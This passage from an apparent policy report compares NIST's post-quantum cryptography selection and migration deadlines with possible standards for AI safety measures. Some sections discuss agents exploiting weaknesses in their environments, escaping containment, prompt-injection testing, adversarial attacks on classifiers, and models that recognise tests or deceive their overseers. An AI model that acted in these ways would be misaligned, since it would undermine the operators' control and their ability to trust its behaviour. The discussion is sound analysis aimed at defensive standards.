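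US agencies now have a definition that comes closer to an official account of a break. NIST's centre CAISSI published it in 2026 in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, written with the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). An "SI control incident" (SI stands for "super intelligence") is one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the policies, controls or security measures its operator has imposed. A "near-miss" is an event that carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of such an incident.

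The definition is useful for deciding what to investigate, but it would be hard to use for judging a contest. Two engineers could disagree about whether an action was "significant", or whether it broke a policy that was only implicit. The agencies leave a common scale of severity to future work. They also exclude cases in which an outsider tricked the agent with planted instructions, because they treat those actions as instructed. A competition for agent safeguards might be meant to test defenses against such attacks.

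### Open attacks on image classifiers

AI researchers have run something close to an open contest on adversarial examples, a problem where they did agree on what counted as a break. An image classifier assigns labels to pictures, and an adversarial example is a picture changed so slightly that a person would hardly notice, but enough to make the classifier choose the wrong label. Researchers usually limited how much an attacker could change each pixel, and an attack within that limit counted as a break if the classifier chose the wrong label.

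*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences that a leading machine-learning conference accepted that year. The designers of all nine argued that their defences would hold against an attacker who knew everything about the classifier and the defence except the random choices made at run time. The study left out two defences that came with security proofs and one whose designers claimed only that it would withstand attackers without inside knowledge.

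The standard attack relies on gradients, which show how a small change to each pixel would affect the classifier's error. An attacker changes the pixels in the direction that most increases the error, recalculates the gradients and repeats. Seven of the nine defences had made the gradients useless, often unintentionally. The attacks then failed, and the designers took this as evidence of security.

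One such defence, thermometer encoding, replaced each colour value with a row of ones and zeros. These values jump instead of changing smoothly, so they have no useful gradient. Athalye and colleagues ran the defence unchanged but used a smooth approximation of it to calculate gradients. Its designers had reported that the strongest version still labelled 80% of pictures correctly under attack, but this new attack reduced that to 30%.

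Another defence resized each picture and added a border, both at random. Its designers had said it was "computationally impossible" for an attack to account for many more of the random choices. Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradients over the possible choices, and accuracy fell from 32.8% to zero.

| Result for the nine defences | Number |
|---|---|
| Completely circumvented | 6 |
| Partly circumvented | 1 |
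| Designers' claims held up | 2 |

The two surviving defences both trained the classifier on adversarial examples. They performed as their designers claimed, but under attack one labelled only 47% of pictures correctly and the other 15%. A key-establishment scheme that exposed half its users' secrets would have failed NIST's first review. Even with a clear definition of a break, a competition may not produce a winner good enough to standardise.

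A contest's results also depend on whether attackers can inspect the defences. The random-resizing defence, combined with training on adversarial examples, placed second among 107 teams in a 2017 competition. Unlike the cryptographers in NIST's competition, the attackers could not inspect what they were attacking. Athalye and colleagues, who had full knowledge of the resizing method, defeated it when it was used without adversarial training. Later safeguards for language models have made casual misuse harder, but Rando and colleagues judged in 2025 that security against the worst attacks had barely improved.

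### A threat that changes with the model

The threat in NIST's competition also changed. Researchers found better attacks on lattices and began using AI models to help. But the attacker's goal and the object under attack stayed the same. When a new method appeared, cryptographers could apply it to the published design and recalculate how much work a break would take, as they did for HAWK in 2026.

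A safeguard for an AI system has to keep working as the system itself changes. A request filter that is adequate for a model with little knowledge of chemistry may be inadequate for the model's successor, which can do more with the same request. Developers also give models new tools and let them work for longer without supervision. A test of last year's model and safeguard may therefore be weak evidence of how well this year's combination works.

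An AI model can also be the source of the threat, whereas an algorithm such as ML-KEM does not look for ways around its own specification. In their incident practices, NIST, the NSA and CISA distinguish control incidents, in which the AI system causes the trouble, from cybersecurity incidents, in which a computer system or its data is the target. The agencies advise developers to assume that agents will frequently find and exploit weaknesses in their surroundings. A test environment that contained one model may therefore fail to contain the next, even if nobody has changed the environment.

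The main obstacle to choosing AI safety measures the way NIST chose algorithms is that "safe behaviour" has no definition comparable to the security requirements for ML-KEM, which a cryptographer can write down in a paragraph. Each new AI model is also a different system to secure, whereas ML-KEM is the same algorithm in every product.

A long selection process makes the problem worse. Almost eight years passed between NIST's call for algorithms in December 2016 and its first post-quantum standards. ChatGPT appeared after NIST had selected Kyber but before it published the final standard. An AI safety competition that opened at the same time as NIST's would probably have asked for defences for image classifiers, and by the time it finished, regulators would have been more worried about language models.

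### Access and rewards for attackers

Cryptographers have long treated attacks as contributions to their field. *Do Alice and Bob Dream of the Oracle?* (2026) describes how scrutiny of DES, the US encryption standard of the 1970s, led to a technique called differential cryptanalysis. Researchers then worked out how to measure a cipher's resistance to it, which influenced the design of AES. An attacker can earn a publication, a reputation and sometimes money. Microsoft, for example, paid Castryck and Decru $50,000 for breaking small challenge versions of SIKE.

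These incentives do not guarantee that anyone will find a flaw. *CryptanalysisBench* (2026), a set of cryptographic problems for testing AI models, includes real weaknesses, some of which experts missed for years. It also includes unsolved problems, where any progress would improve on the best known attack. On most tests of AI safeguards, by contrast, a better score may only show that someone has found a way to satisfy the judge.

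Researchers can also earn publications by attacking AI safeguards, and developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic have paid people to find ways around theirs. Access is the larger difficulty, because many leading models run on the developer's own computers and outsiders can only send prompts and read the answers. Rando and colleagues note that developers change these systems without announcing it, so a researcher may be unable to repeat an attack or tell which change stopped it. Developers who run their own prize schemes also decide which product people may attack and which results qualify.

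Greater openness would help researchers but could weaken some safeguards. In cryptography, designers can publish everything about an algorithm because security depends on a short secret key, which each user generates separately. A filter for harmful requests has no such key, so someone who obtains a copy can test rewordings against it in private until one gets through. Open-weight models give researchers the best access, but they also let attackers change the model as well as the prompt. A competition would have to require safeguards that still work after full disclosure, which would exclude many of the measures developers use now.

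### The measures that come closest

*Model-weight security* protects the files that contain a model's trained parameters. Failure is unusually easy to define, because it happens when someone without permission obtains a usable copy. In 2024 RAND researchers proposed five levels of protection, each defined by the attackers it should stop, from amateurs to the most capable states. These levels resemble NIST's five strength categories, except that nobody can measure a spy agency's abilities as a number of computing operations.

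A company's overall protection of its model weights would make a poor competition entry, because it depends on buildings, staff and networks as much as on any product. A specialised chip that decrypts the weights only inside itself would be a better candidate. Designers could submit rival chips, and outsiders could try to extract a test file from them. A successful attacker could prove the break by publishing the file's contents. Protection against theft is irrelevant for open-weight models, because their weights are already public.

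*Content provenance* comes even closer to cryptography. One common method attaches a signed record to an image or video, stating which tool made it. Forging the record would require breaking a digital signature or stealing a key, so cryptographers' existing definition applies. Removing the record is much easier, since a screenshot doesn't include it. Watermarks are meant to solve this by hiding a signal in the picture itself. A contest at the 2024 NeurIPS machine-learning conference invited teams to erase such watermarks without spoiling the images, and the winning entry removed about 95% of them. The contest gave a clear result, but a discouraging one for anyone hoping to standardise those watermarks.

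*Incident reporting* cannot be tested against an attacker, but a standards body could still compare proposed forms and procedures by having companies try them on the same past cases. Reports in a common format would also be easier to combine, so companies have some of the same reason to agree on one as they do on a communications protocol. Deciding who must report, and to whom, is harder. More than 400 people attended a NIST meeting on AI incidents in May 2026, and the agency's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists information sharing and the division of responsibilities among developers, deployers and users as work still to do.

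A competition would be least able to judge evidence that a model's aims are safe. If a developer claims that its model would not deceive the people overseeing it, good behaviour in a test does not prove the claim, because the model may recognise tests and behave differently elsewhere. Bad behaviour is easier to demonstrate, but observers may disagree about whether it reveals a lasting aim, a misunderstanding or an ambiguous instruction. Judges would find it hard to rank rival methods for detecting dangerous aims because they lack a reliable set of correct answers. Researchers can train models to have known bad aims and ask entrants to find them, but success on those models may not carry over to aims that arise by accident.

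### What standards bodies publish instead

NIST and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) have mostly written guidance on managing risk and designing tests. The oldest of the main US documents is NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, published in January 2023. In it, NIST asks organisations to assign responsibility for AI risks, identify and measure them, and act on the results, but lets each organisation choose its own measurements and decide how much risk to accept. NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017), a web page updated in September 2026, lists a concept note for a version of the framework aimed at critical infrastructure.

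ISO/IEC 42001 has a similar purpose but is written so that auditors can certify an organisation against it. The organisation must adopt an AI policy, assess risks, audit itself and correct problems. The standard lists possible controls, and an organisation can leave some out if it explains why.

The ten incident practices of October 2026 are more concrete. They are voluntary and mainly address organisations that train or test highly capable agents with little human supervision. They cover preparing for incidents, detecting them, responding, recovering and reporting. Some of the advice is technical, such as that developers should give agents access only to what their tasks require, restrict network connections to an approved list where possible, and use computing environments that they discard after one use. Developers should also have people and AI systems attack these controls before relying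 on them. NIST, NSA and CISA do not compare competing products or say how many attacks a control must survive.

CAISSI's November draft deals with tests. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) invites comments on the draft until 22 February 2027. "Uplift" is the extra ability people gain from using AI, for example to carry out a cyberattack. A simple study would give two groups the same task, let only one group use the model, and compare their results. Repeating the study with different safeguards switched on could show which reduced uplift most, but only for that task, that model and people with similar skills.

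Other NIST projects show that testing remains unsettled. NIST's draft *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which covers automated tests of language models, acknowledges that consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge." In August 2026, NIST proposed the TEVV-Athlon Framework, a four-stage method to help organisations build their own evaluations. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) presents this as an alternative to one-size-fits-all tests. Customised tests may suit each organisation better, but they make safeguards harder to compare across organisations.

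The project most like a competition is NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*, which opened in July 2026. Volunteers submit models, and NIST tests them on data the developers have not seen. According to NIST (2026), every model faces the same data and metrics, so developers can see how theirs compares with others. The first three tasks involve analysing images for quantum science, genomics and public safety. NIST therefore has a working system for ranking AI models on these tasks, but it does not measure how well a safeguard resists attack.

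| Document or programme | Status in December 2026 | What it provides |
|---|---|---|
| AI Risk Management Framework | In use since 2023 | A process |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | In use since 2023 | A process that auditors can certify |
| Ten incident practices | Published October 2026 | A process with some technical controls |
| Uplift evaluation | Draft, open for comment | Guidance on a type of test |
| Automated benchmark evaluation | Draft released for comment until March 2026 | Guidance on a type of test |
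| TEVV-Athlon Framework | Draft released for comment until October 2026 | A process for designing tests |
| AITE | Running since July 2026 | Common tests that rank models |

None of these ranks rival safety measures and selects a winner, but NIST is doing some of the groundwork. On 9 November, NIST (2026) released a draft to inform later standards. It classifies attacks on AI systems by the attacker's goals, abilities and knowledge, and includes a glossary of common terms. A competition would need this shared vocabulary before it could set rules for attackers.

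### A competition for narrow components

A competition is easiest to justify for a small component whose failure anyone can recognise, such as the software that contains agents under test. Entrants would submit containment software, and attackers would receive its complete code. Organisers could place a marked server outside the test environment and count any message that reached it as a break. A competition could also test defences against instructions hidden in web pages or emails. Rando and colleagues note that the success of these attacks is often easy to measure, because an agent either sends the forbidden email or does not.

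Holding the competition in rounds could help it keep up with some of the change in the threat. Entrants would freeze their software for each round, and organisers would bring in newer models as attackers for the next. If an entry held against one generation of models and failed against the next, buyers would have some idea of how long its protection might last. Prizes could attract people who would otherwise keep a flaw secret or sell it. The organisers would also need careful isolation. The October practices advise using AI systems for such attacks only where an action outside the intended scope could not harm critical systems.

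A competition should also select backups that rely on different assumptions, as NIST did when it chose HQC. Combining similar safeguards may add little. Athalye and colleagues observe that combined defences are usually not much stronger than the strongest one. Two filters trained on similar examples may miss the same harmful request, but a strict limit on network access could still stop an agent after both had failed.

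Rando and colleagues call for this kind of narrowing, arguing that if the field cannot make progress on carefully defined problems, it has little hope of solving vaguer ones. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) makes a similar case and also blames the earlier lack of progress on researchers who pursued better benchmark scores without rigorously evaluating their defences.

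The main objection, as that criticism suggests, is that a competition would standardise whatever is easiest to measure. In image-classifier research, for example, researchers adopted the limit on pixel changes because it was precise, although they knew that a classifier could withstand attacks within that limit and still be insecure. Athalye and colleagues note that training against one measure of pixel change gave only limited protection when attackers used another. If a standard had required that training, companies could have complied and still been open to slightly different attacks.

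Cryptographic standards are narrow too. FIPS 203 doesn't protect against stolen laptops or careless administrators, but it is valuable because much of security depends on key establishment. A containment standard could be worthwhile for the same reason if escapes from test environments cause much of the harm from AI. It would not prevent a model from giving a user dangerous help while staying inside its permitted environment.

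## How the cryptographic deadlines were set and whom they bind

When NIST published its first post-quantum standards in August 2024, RSA and elliptic curves stayed on its list of approved algorithms, so an agency could ignore the new standards without breaking any rule. In a November 2024 draft, NIST proposed dates for withdrawing approval of the old algorithms. It settled the dates in the final version, Internal Report (IR) 8547, published on 27 October 2026. The White House and the National Security Agency have set their own dates, some of them earlier and with more legal force.

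### Deprecated, then disallowed

NIST gives each algorithm in its standards a status, and Moody and colleagues define the terms in the draft. Agencies can use an *acceptable* algorithm as the standards describe. They can also use a *deprecated* one, but the data's owner must examine the security risk and decide whether to accept it. They cannot use a *disallowed* algorithm for the stated purpose. NIST can also permit *legacy use*, which lets an agency decrypt old files or verify old signatures but not protect anything new.

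In its final report, NIST deprecates RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography after 2030 and disallows them after 2035. It left five years between the two steps to give lower-risk systems and older technology more time, according to EconoTimes.

In the 2024 draft, the 2030 step covered only the weakest keys still in use, those with 112 bits of strength against ordinary computers. RSA with a 2,048-bit modulus is in this group, while 3,072-bit RSA and the curve P-256 offer about 128 bits. NIST had previously planned to disallow 112-bit public-key cryptography at the start of 2031. The draft changed this to deprecation instead, because otherwise many agencies would have had to lengthen their RSA keys and then replace RSA a few years later.

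The draft's 2030 step therefore came from an earlier plan that dealt with ordinary computers. Longer keys add little protection against Shor's algorithm, yet the draft would have left P-256 fully approved until NIST disallowed it. Moody (2024) announced the draft and invited comments in a mailing-list thread titled *NISTIR 8647, Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (the title misprints the report's number). Within an hour, Mike Gardiner replied that it seemed odd to treat algorithms as acceptable until a few months before banning them, and asked why NIST did not deprecate them all in 2030 or 2033.

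NIST apparently now shares this view. Ivezic (*NIST IR 8547 Final*, 2026) reports that the final version of NIST IR 8547 deprecates RSA and elliptic curves at all approved key sizes after 2030. Maldonado (*NIST fija el calendario para jubilar la criptografía clásica*, 2026) gives the same dates and mentions no exception for longer keys.

| Old algorithms | Draft, November 2024 | Final report, October 2026, according to press accounts |
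|---|---|---|
| 112-bit strength, such as 2,048-bit RSA | Deprecated after 2030, disallowed after 2035 | Deprecated after 2030, disallowed after 2035 |
| 128-bit strength or more, such as P-256 | Acceptable until disallowed after 2035 | Deprecated after 2030, disallowed after 2035 |

The change matters because P-256 is common on the web. Under the draft, a company could have met the 2030 date by switching from 2,048-bit RSA to P-256, which a quantum computer could also break.

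Most ciphers and hash functions that do not use public keys remain approved. Known quantum attacks threaten them much less than they threaten public-key algorithms, so NIST does not expect agencies to replace AES as part of this migration.

#### What happens to hybrids

The draft also left unclear whether hybrids, which combine an old algorithm with a post-quantum one, would still be allowed. Daniel J. Bernstein asked on the list whether the ban on elliptic curves would extend to them. He wanted NIST to retire elliptic curves used alone much sooner and to state that hybrids could stay. John Mattsson of Ericsson predicted that the 2035 date would push most industries towards hybrids. He expected that companies would have to deploy the first post-quantum software available, much of which had serious bugs, and would want an older algorithm as a safety net. Gardiner thought the extra complexity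 of hybrids would cause exploitable bugs, and that their benefit would last only a few years.

Andrew Regenscheid, one of the report's authors, replied that the ban was not meant to apply to hybrids that include an approved post-quantum algorithm. After 2035, NIST will treat the elliptic-curve half as broken and accept the hybrid if the post-quantum half is secure by itself.

Even with that settled, the date creates work for protocol designers. NIST's guidance lets a program join two shared secrets and derive its working key from the result, provided that an approved method produced at least one of them. Darren Johnson of Thales asked whether the approved secret has to come first. One proposed hybrid for web traffic puts the P-256 secret first, partly because certified P-256 software is easier to find. If the order matters, that protocol would stop complying when NIST disallows P-256, even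 though its security would be unchanged. Russ Housley warned that every implementer would then have to change software that already worked. According to Ivezic, NIST's final report confirms that hybrid key exchange can pass its testing programme for cryptographic products.

### Where 2035 came from

The 2035 date comes from National Security Memorandum 10 (NSM-10), which President Biden signed in May 2022. It set the goal of removing "as much of the quantum risk as is feasible by 2035". It also called for a timetable to move as many systems as possible off the old algorithms within a decade of the first post-quantum standards. The government based its timing on when replacements would be available because nobody knew when a CRQC would arrive.

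Ten years is a fast schedule by NIST's own estimate. Moody and colleagues write in the draft that a new algorithm can take 10 to 20 years to reach full use, because companies have to build it into products and customers have to buy and install those products. Counting from August 2024, that range runs from 2034 to 2044.

Whether 2035 is soon enough depends on Mosca's inequality. In the draft's notation, with x for the years of secrecy, y for the years of migration and z for the years until a CRQC, an organisation will be too late for some of its data if

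x + y > z.

Suppose that at the end of 2026 a health agency holds records that must stay secret for 10 years, that it will finish migrating at the end of 2030, and that a CRQC will arrive at the end of 2035. Then x is 10, y is 4 and z is 9, so x + y exceeds z by 5. An attacker who has recorded all the agency's traffic will be able to read five years' worth of it, sent from the end of 2025 to the end of 2030, while it should still be secret. If the agency takes until the end of 2035 to migrate, y rises to 9 and the exposed traffic doubles to ten years' worth. To expose nothing, the agency would have had to finish by the end of 2025.

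In this example no future deadline can prevent the loss, but an earlier deadline reduces it. That is a good reason to migrate key establishment first and to start with the records that must stay secret longest.

For signatures that are checked at once, such as those used to log in, x drops out, so the agency only needs y to be no greater than z. The calculation is different when a manufacturer fixes the signature check in hardware. If an agency buys such a device in 2026 and uses it for 15 years, the device will still be accepting updates using the same check in 2041. The deadline that matters is therefore the one for purchases, because a deadline for replacing software would come too late to help.

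### Who is bound

IR 8547 describes how NIST intends to change the standards that bind federal agencies, but it is not binding itself. Those standards include Special Publication 800-131A, which lists the status of each algorithm. NIST can also set earlier dates for particular uses. In the draft, it singled out key establishment in interactive protocols such as TLS, which protects web connections, because attackers can record that traffic now.

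#### Federal agencies

The strictest dates for civilian agencies come from an executive order President Trump signed on 22 June 2026. It is numbered 14412 in the Federal Register and 14409 on the White House website. Coker reports that agencies must move their high-value assets and high-impact systems to post-quantum key establishment by 31 December 2030 and to post-quantum signatures by 31 December 2031. A high-value asset is a system or set of data so important that its loss would seriously damage an agency's work. A high-impact system is one where a security failure could have severe or catastrophic effects.

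News accounts disagree about which systems the order's earlier deadlines cover. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, writes that the order moved the deadline for the whole federal transition from 2035 to 2030. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, write that the earlier dates apply only to high-value and high-impact systems and that agencies have until 2035 for the rest. The narrower reading is almost certainly correct, because EconoTimes and Coker also limit the earlier dates to these systems, and NIST would have had little reason to publish a 2035 date in October if the order had already abolished it.

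Under the order, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) and the National Cyber Director lead the migration, while the Department of Commerce, the NSA and the Department of Homeland Security write guidance for agencies (White House, *President Donald J. Trump Secures the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks*, 2026). The government has 270 days, until 19 March 2027, to publish the minimum contents of a "cryptographic bill of materials", an inventory of the cryptography inside a product. An agency that receives this inventory from its suppliers is more likely to know what it must replace.

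OMB, which oversees agencies' budgets and management, turned the order into instructions within days. Under its memorandum M-26-15, agencies must migrate in phases and send OMB a plan (Kelley, 2026, *OMB issues instructions for agency migration to quantum-proof encryption*). OMB can then check each agency's progress against its plan. Both the order and the memorandum direct agencies to begin with their most sensitive systems.

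NIST concedes that the order's dates "leave little margin". The first falls just over six years after the standards were finalized. GAO found in October that none of 24 large agencies had fully prepared.

#### National security systems

Classified and military networks follow separate rules. In 2022 the NSA published the Commercial National Security Algorithm Suite 2.0 (CNSA 2.0), a list of algorithms for these systems. The list is narrower than NIST's and includes only the largest version of ML-KEM for key establishment and only the largest version of ML-DSA for general-purpose signatures. A product that uses a smaller version of ML-KEM can therefore comply with FIPS 203 and still be unacceptable to a military buyer.

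The binding rule comes from the Committee on National Security Systems, which makes policy for these networks. NSA (2026) explained on 1 October that new commercial systems must be able to support quantum-resistant algorithms from 2027, and that by 2030 agencies are to phase out older systems that cannot. Otto describes the first requirement more strongly, as a duty to *use* the new algorithms in purchases from 1 January 2027. The NSA's wording allows systems that can run the algorithms but do not yet have them switched on.

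Starting with purchases makes sense for equipment that no one can update later. On 2 December, NSA (2026) advised buyers to prioritize firmware signatures and "hardware roots of trust", the built-in components a device uses to check its software. If a buyer accepts the old algorithms in these parts, replacing the hardware may be the only remedy. The NSA also wants systems to have spare memory and processing power so that they can take on other algorithms later, which would be useful if ML-KEM or ML-DSA turned out to be weaker than expected.

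#### Contractors and everyone else

The government can set requirements for many private companies because it is their customer. Kim (2026), in *Trump Quantum Orders Set 2031 Deadline, Cite 'Harvest Now' Threat*, reports that an amendment to the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the rulebook for government purchases, will extend the 2030 requirement to federal contractors. A company can avoid changing its algorithms by no longer selling to the government, but that would be expensive for a large software supplier.

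Companies with no federal business do not have to meet any of these dates, but they may still have to migrate because of their customers, their own regulators or the software they buy.

| Who | What applies | Main dates |
|---|---|---|
| Operators of national security systems | National security systems policy and CNSA 2.0 | New commercial systems from 2027; unsupported older systems phased out by 2030 |
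| Agencies with high-value or high-impact systems | Executive Order 14412 and M-26-15 | Key establishment by end of 2030, signatures by end of 2031 |
| Agencies, for their other systems | NIST standards, following NSM-10 | Old algorithms deprecated after 2030, disallowed after 2035 |
| Federal contractors | Planned procurement rule | 2030 |
| Other companies and foreign governments | No US obligation | None |

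### Why some companies chose 2029

Google, Cloudflare and Microsoft have all set 2029 as their deadline for full migration, Coker reports. No US rule requires this. As recently as August 2025, Microsoft planned to finish in 2033. Researchers have sharply reduced their estimates of how large a CRQC has to be, which partly explains the earlier date.

Qubits, a quantum computer's counterpart to bits, make errors far too often for a long calculation, so engineers plan to combine many physical qubits into one reliable "logical" qubit. In 2019 Craig Gidney of Google and Martin Ekerå estimated that a machine would need 20 million physical qubits to factor a 2,048-bit RSA number in eight hours. In May 2025 Gidney reduced the estimate to fewer than one million, with a running time of less than a week.

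He did this without assuming better hardware. The new method does the arithmetic approximately and in small pieces, so it needs fewer logical qubits at once. It also packs idle qubits more densely and needs fewer resources to prepare the special quantum states that some operations consume. The calculation takes longer than in the 2019 design, but an attacker who wants to read a government's old messages can wait a week.

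Elliptic curves look even easier to break. In March 2026 Google researchers estimated that a machine with fewer than 500,000 physical qubits could break a 256-bit curve in minutes. Another group that month proposed a machine made from individually controlled atoms, which might need as few as 10,000 qubits but would run much more slowly. Both machines are far beyond anything that exists, because nobody has kept so many qubits working together with so few errors.

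These papers shortened the expected wait for a CRQC even though no one had built a larger machine. A company that had been comfortable with z = 15 might now plan for z = 5, which Microsoft has mentioned as a possibility. If its data must stay secret for even a few years, the company is already late in migrating.

Google announced its 2029 target in March 2026, citing progress in hardware and error correction as well as the lower estimates. Large technology companies can also move faster than most agencies because they write much of their own software, and they face no penalty for missing targets they set themselves.

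The federal timetable has no similar provision for adjusting to new research. Mike Ounsworth pointed out in the 2024 mailing-list thread that NIST had given itself no means of bringing the dates forward if quantum computing advanced faster than expected. The White House brought them forward in 2026 for the most sensitive systems, but this took a presidential order. After Anthropic published its lattice results and the NSA issued its warning, NIST urged organisations to "aggressively accelerate" their planned transition, beginning with high-risk and critical systems. It also called re-examining its projections "both prudent and urgent".

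Ounsworth raised a related problem with defining the groups by bits of strength. If someone found a faster way to factor on ordinary computers, a given RSA key would drop into a weaker group, and its status would change even though the product using it had not changed.

### Other governments' dates and algorithms

Governments elsewhere have mostly settled on dates between 2030 and 2035, but they differ on what must be done by then. Coker places the milestones of Canada, Australia, Japan and the UK between 2028 and 2030. The UK's 2028 milestone is for organisations to find where they use vulnerable cryptography and make a plan, while Australia wants the whole migration finished by 2030.

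| Government | Early steps | Most important systems | Completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK (March 2025 timetable) | Search and initial plan by 2028 | 2031 | 2035 |
| EU (June 2025 roadmap) | Member states begin by end of 2026 | End of 2030 | End of 2035 for medium-risk uses |
| Australia | Plan by end of 2026 | Migration begun by end of 2028 | End of 2030 |
| France | Post-quantum support needed for state security qualification from 2027 | No separate date | Buyers advised to avoid products without it from 2030 |

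The UK timetable is guidance from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), and the EU roadmap is an agreement among national cybersecurity authorities rather than a law. Neither has the force of the US executive order. In December 2026 the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, called on organisations with sensitive data or critical systems to migrate faster. Otto reports that he still recommended "a measured approach" for most users.

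Australia goes further than the United States in one respect. Its signals intelligence agency has told government bodies to stop using the smaller versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA after 2030, along with RSA and elliptic curves. A supplier that chose the middle-sized version of ML-KEM, which many browsers use, would need to upgrade again for Australian government customers.

France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, has generally required companies to combine post-quantum algorithms with older ones for now, except for hash-based signatures. The NSA has said that it trusts the CNSA 2.0 algorithms enough not to require such hybrids. Suppliers can often satisfy both agencies by offering two settings, but each extra setting needs testing and gives administrators another chance to choose the wrong one.

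These countries all build on the algorithms that NIST selected. South Korea instead ran its own competition and in January 2025 chose SMAUG-T and NTRU+ for key establishment and HAETAE and AIMer for signatures. Three of the four are based on structured lattices, as ML-KEM and ML-DSA are. South Korea thus gained control over the selection but relatively little protection against a general advance in attacks on lattices. It aims to complete its migration by 2035.

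China already has its own elliptic-curve standard, SM2, and requires domestic cryptography for some uses. In February 2025 its Institute of Commercial Cryptography Standards invited proposals from around the world for a new generation of algorithms, including public-key ones. The history of Dual_EC_DRBG gives a government that suspects the NSA of influencing NIST enough reason to choose its algorithms separately.

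A multinational company may therefore have to support American, Korean and Chinese algorithms in the same product. This costs less if the company has cryptographic agility, the ability to replace an algorithm without rebuilding the system. Both ends of a connection must support the same algorithm, which helped NIST's algorithms spread but can also keep a national algorithm in use within a large enough market.

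### SHA-1 as an earlier test

NIST has used the same two steps before, with SHA-1, a hash function it published in 1995. For years, most website certificates depended on it. The company that issues a certificate signs a hash of its contents. If an attacker can create two certificates with the same hash, one harmless and one fraudulent, they can have the harmless one signed and copy the signature to the other. Researchers demonstrated this in 2008 with an older hash function, MD5, and obtained a certificate that would have let them impersonate any website.

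Finding two inputs with the same SHA-1 hash should have taken about 2^80 operations. In 2005 Xiaoyun Wang, Yiqun Lisa Yin and Hongbo Yu described an attack that needed only about 2^69. That was still too much computation to carry out in practice, but NIST told federal agencies the next year to stop using SHA-1 for signatures after 2010. A replacement, SHA-2, had existed since 2002.

In January 2011 NIST postponed its ban on agencies generating SHA-1 signatures, allowing the practice as deprecated until the end of 2013. Little had changed outside the government by then. In February 2014 the internet survey company Netcraft found that more than nine in ten web certificates still used SHA-1. NIST's own website used a SHA-1 certificate issued a few weeks after the ban took effect.

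Browser makers put pressure on website owners who had ignored NIST for years. In November 2013 Microsoft announced that Windows would start rejecting SHA-1 website certificates in 2017. Google went further in September 2014, saying that within months Chrome would start warning visitors to sites whose SHA-1 certificates expired in 2017 or later. In October 2014 an association of browser makers and certificate issuers agreed that its members would stop issuing SHA-1 certificates at the start of 2016.

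By October 2016 fewer than 1% of Firefox's encrypted connections used SHA-1 certificates, according to Mozilla, which makes the browser. Chrome and Firefox stopped accepting such certificates from public issuers in early 2017, more than three years after NIST's ban. Most of the web had already switched by 23 February 2017, when researchers at Google and CWI, a research institute in Amsterdam, gave the first public demonstration of the attack by publishing two different documents with the same SHA-1 hash.

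The browsers' refusal was probably the main reason for the rapid change. Microsoft's ending of support for Windows XP in April 2014 also helped, because old versions of XP could not read SHA-2 certificates, which had given website owners a reason to wait. NIST's dates made the browser makers' job easier, because they could point to a public body's judgement that SHA-1 was unsafe and to a replacement that it had already approved.

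Even so, browser makers had to make exceptions. When Firefox began rejecting newly issued SHA-1 certificates in January 2016, some users lost access to every encrypted website because security products on their computers or networks were creating new SHA-1 certificates to inspect the traffic. Mozilla temporarily reversed the change. A month later it let the payment company Worldpay obtain a few more SHA-1 certificates, because thousands of shop payment terminals could not handle anything newer.

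SHA-1 also remained in use in places that browsers do not control. In December 2022 NIST announced that it would end the remaining approved uses of SHA-1 by the end of 2030, twenty years after its first deadline for ending the function's use in signatures.

The post-quantum migration is in some ways harder than the move from SHA-1 to SHA-2. That move barely changed the size of a certificate, whereas the smallest ML-DSA signature is 2,420 bytes and a P-256 signature is 64. Browser makers could again refuse old certificates once enough websites have new ones. But a browser never connects to most of a bank's internal systems or to the controller in a power station, so the owners of those systems will have to find and replace the old algorithms themselves.

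## Whether AI safety rules can carry similar deadlines

NIST could set an end date for RSA because it could name the algorithm and had already published a replacement. Few AI practices that regulators might want to phase out meet both conditions. The European Union has set dates for the widest range of AI duties, but in July 2026 it postponed the largest group of them, a few days before they were due to take effect.

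### What a date could retire

A model version is easy to identify by its product name and files, and a cloud host can list the customers who still use it. Developers already withdraw old hosted models on announced dates. But retiring a model makes people safer only if its replacement is safer. Shor's algorithm breaks RSA but not ML-KEM, so an agency that replaces RSA with ML-KEM removes that weakness. A new AI model may share its predecessor's faults and, being more capable, do more harm. Open-weight models are also hard to trace, because people rename, merge and retrain their copies.

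A missing safeguard is harder to define, but EU legislators have done so in one case. Since 2 December 2026 the EU has banned AI systems that make realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) applies the ban to systems intended for that purpose, and to others that can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such images if the provider lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. An inspector can test the safeguards by trying to produce the images, although a court may have to decide how much prevention is adequate. Nobody needed a replacement for the banned systems, so legislators could allow less than five months between adopting the law and applying the ban. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview of the law, lists eight other practices that the EU has banned since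 February 2025, including social scoring.

One recent EU deadline works much like a cryptographic one. Companies that offer AI systems for generating images, text or sound must mark the output so that software can recognise it as artificial. Providers of systems on the market before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December to add the marks. As with cryptography, old products had to change and methods for doing so already existed, though people can remove many of the marks.

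A regulator can also forbid releases without published test results, since anyone can see that a report is missing, though experts would have to judge whether the tests were any good. Some dangers cannot be specified clearly enough to write a workable rule against them. For example, no agency could set a 2030 deadline for developers to stop using models that deceive their overseers, because no test reliably identifies such models.

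| Possible target | Can an inspector find it? | Is a replacement ready? |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted model version | Yes, in the host's records | Usually, but it may be no safer |
| Open-weight model version | Only some copies | Users can keep the old one |
| Unmarked AI-generated media | Yes, by checking a system's output | Partly, since many marks are removable |
| Release without published tests | Yes | Yes, leading developers already publish tests |
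| Poorly tested release | Only with expert judgement | No agreed test |
| Model with hidden aims | Not reliably | No |

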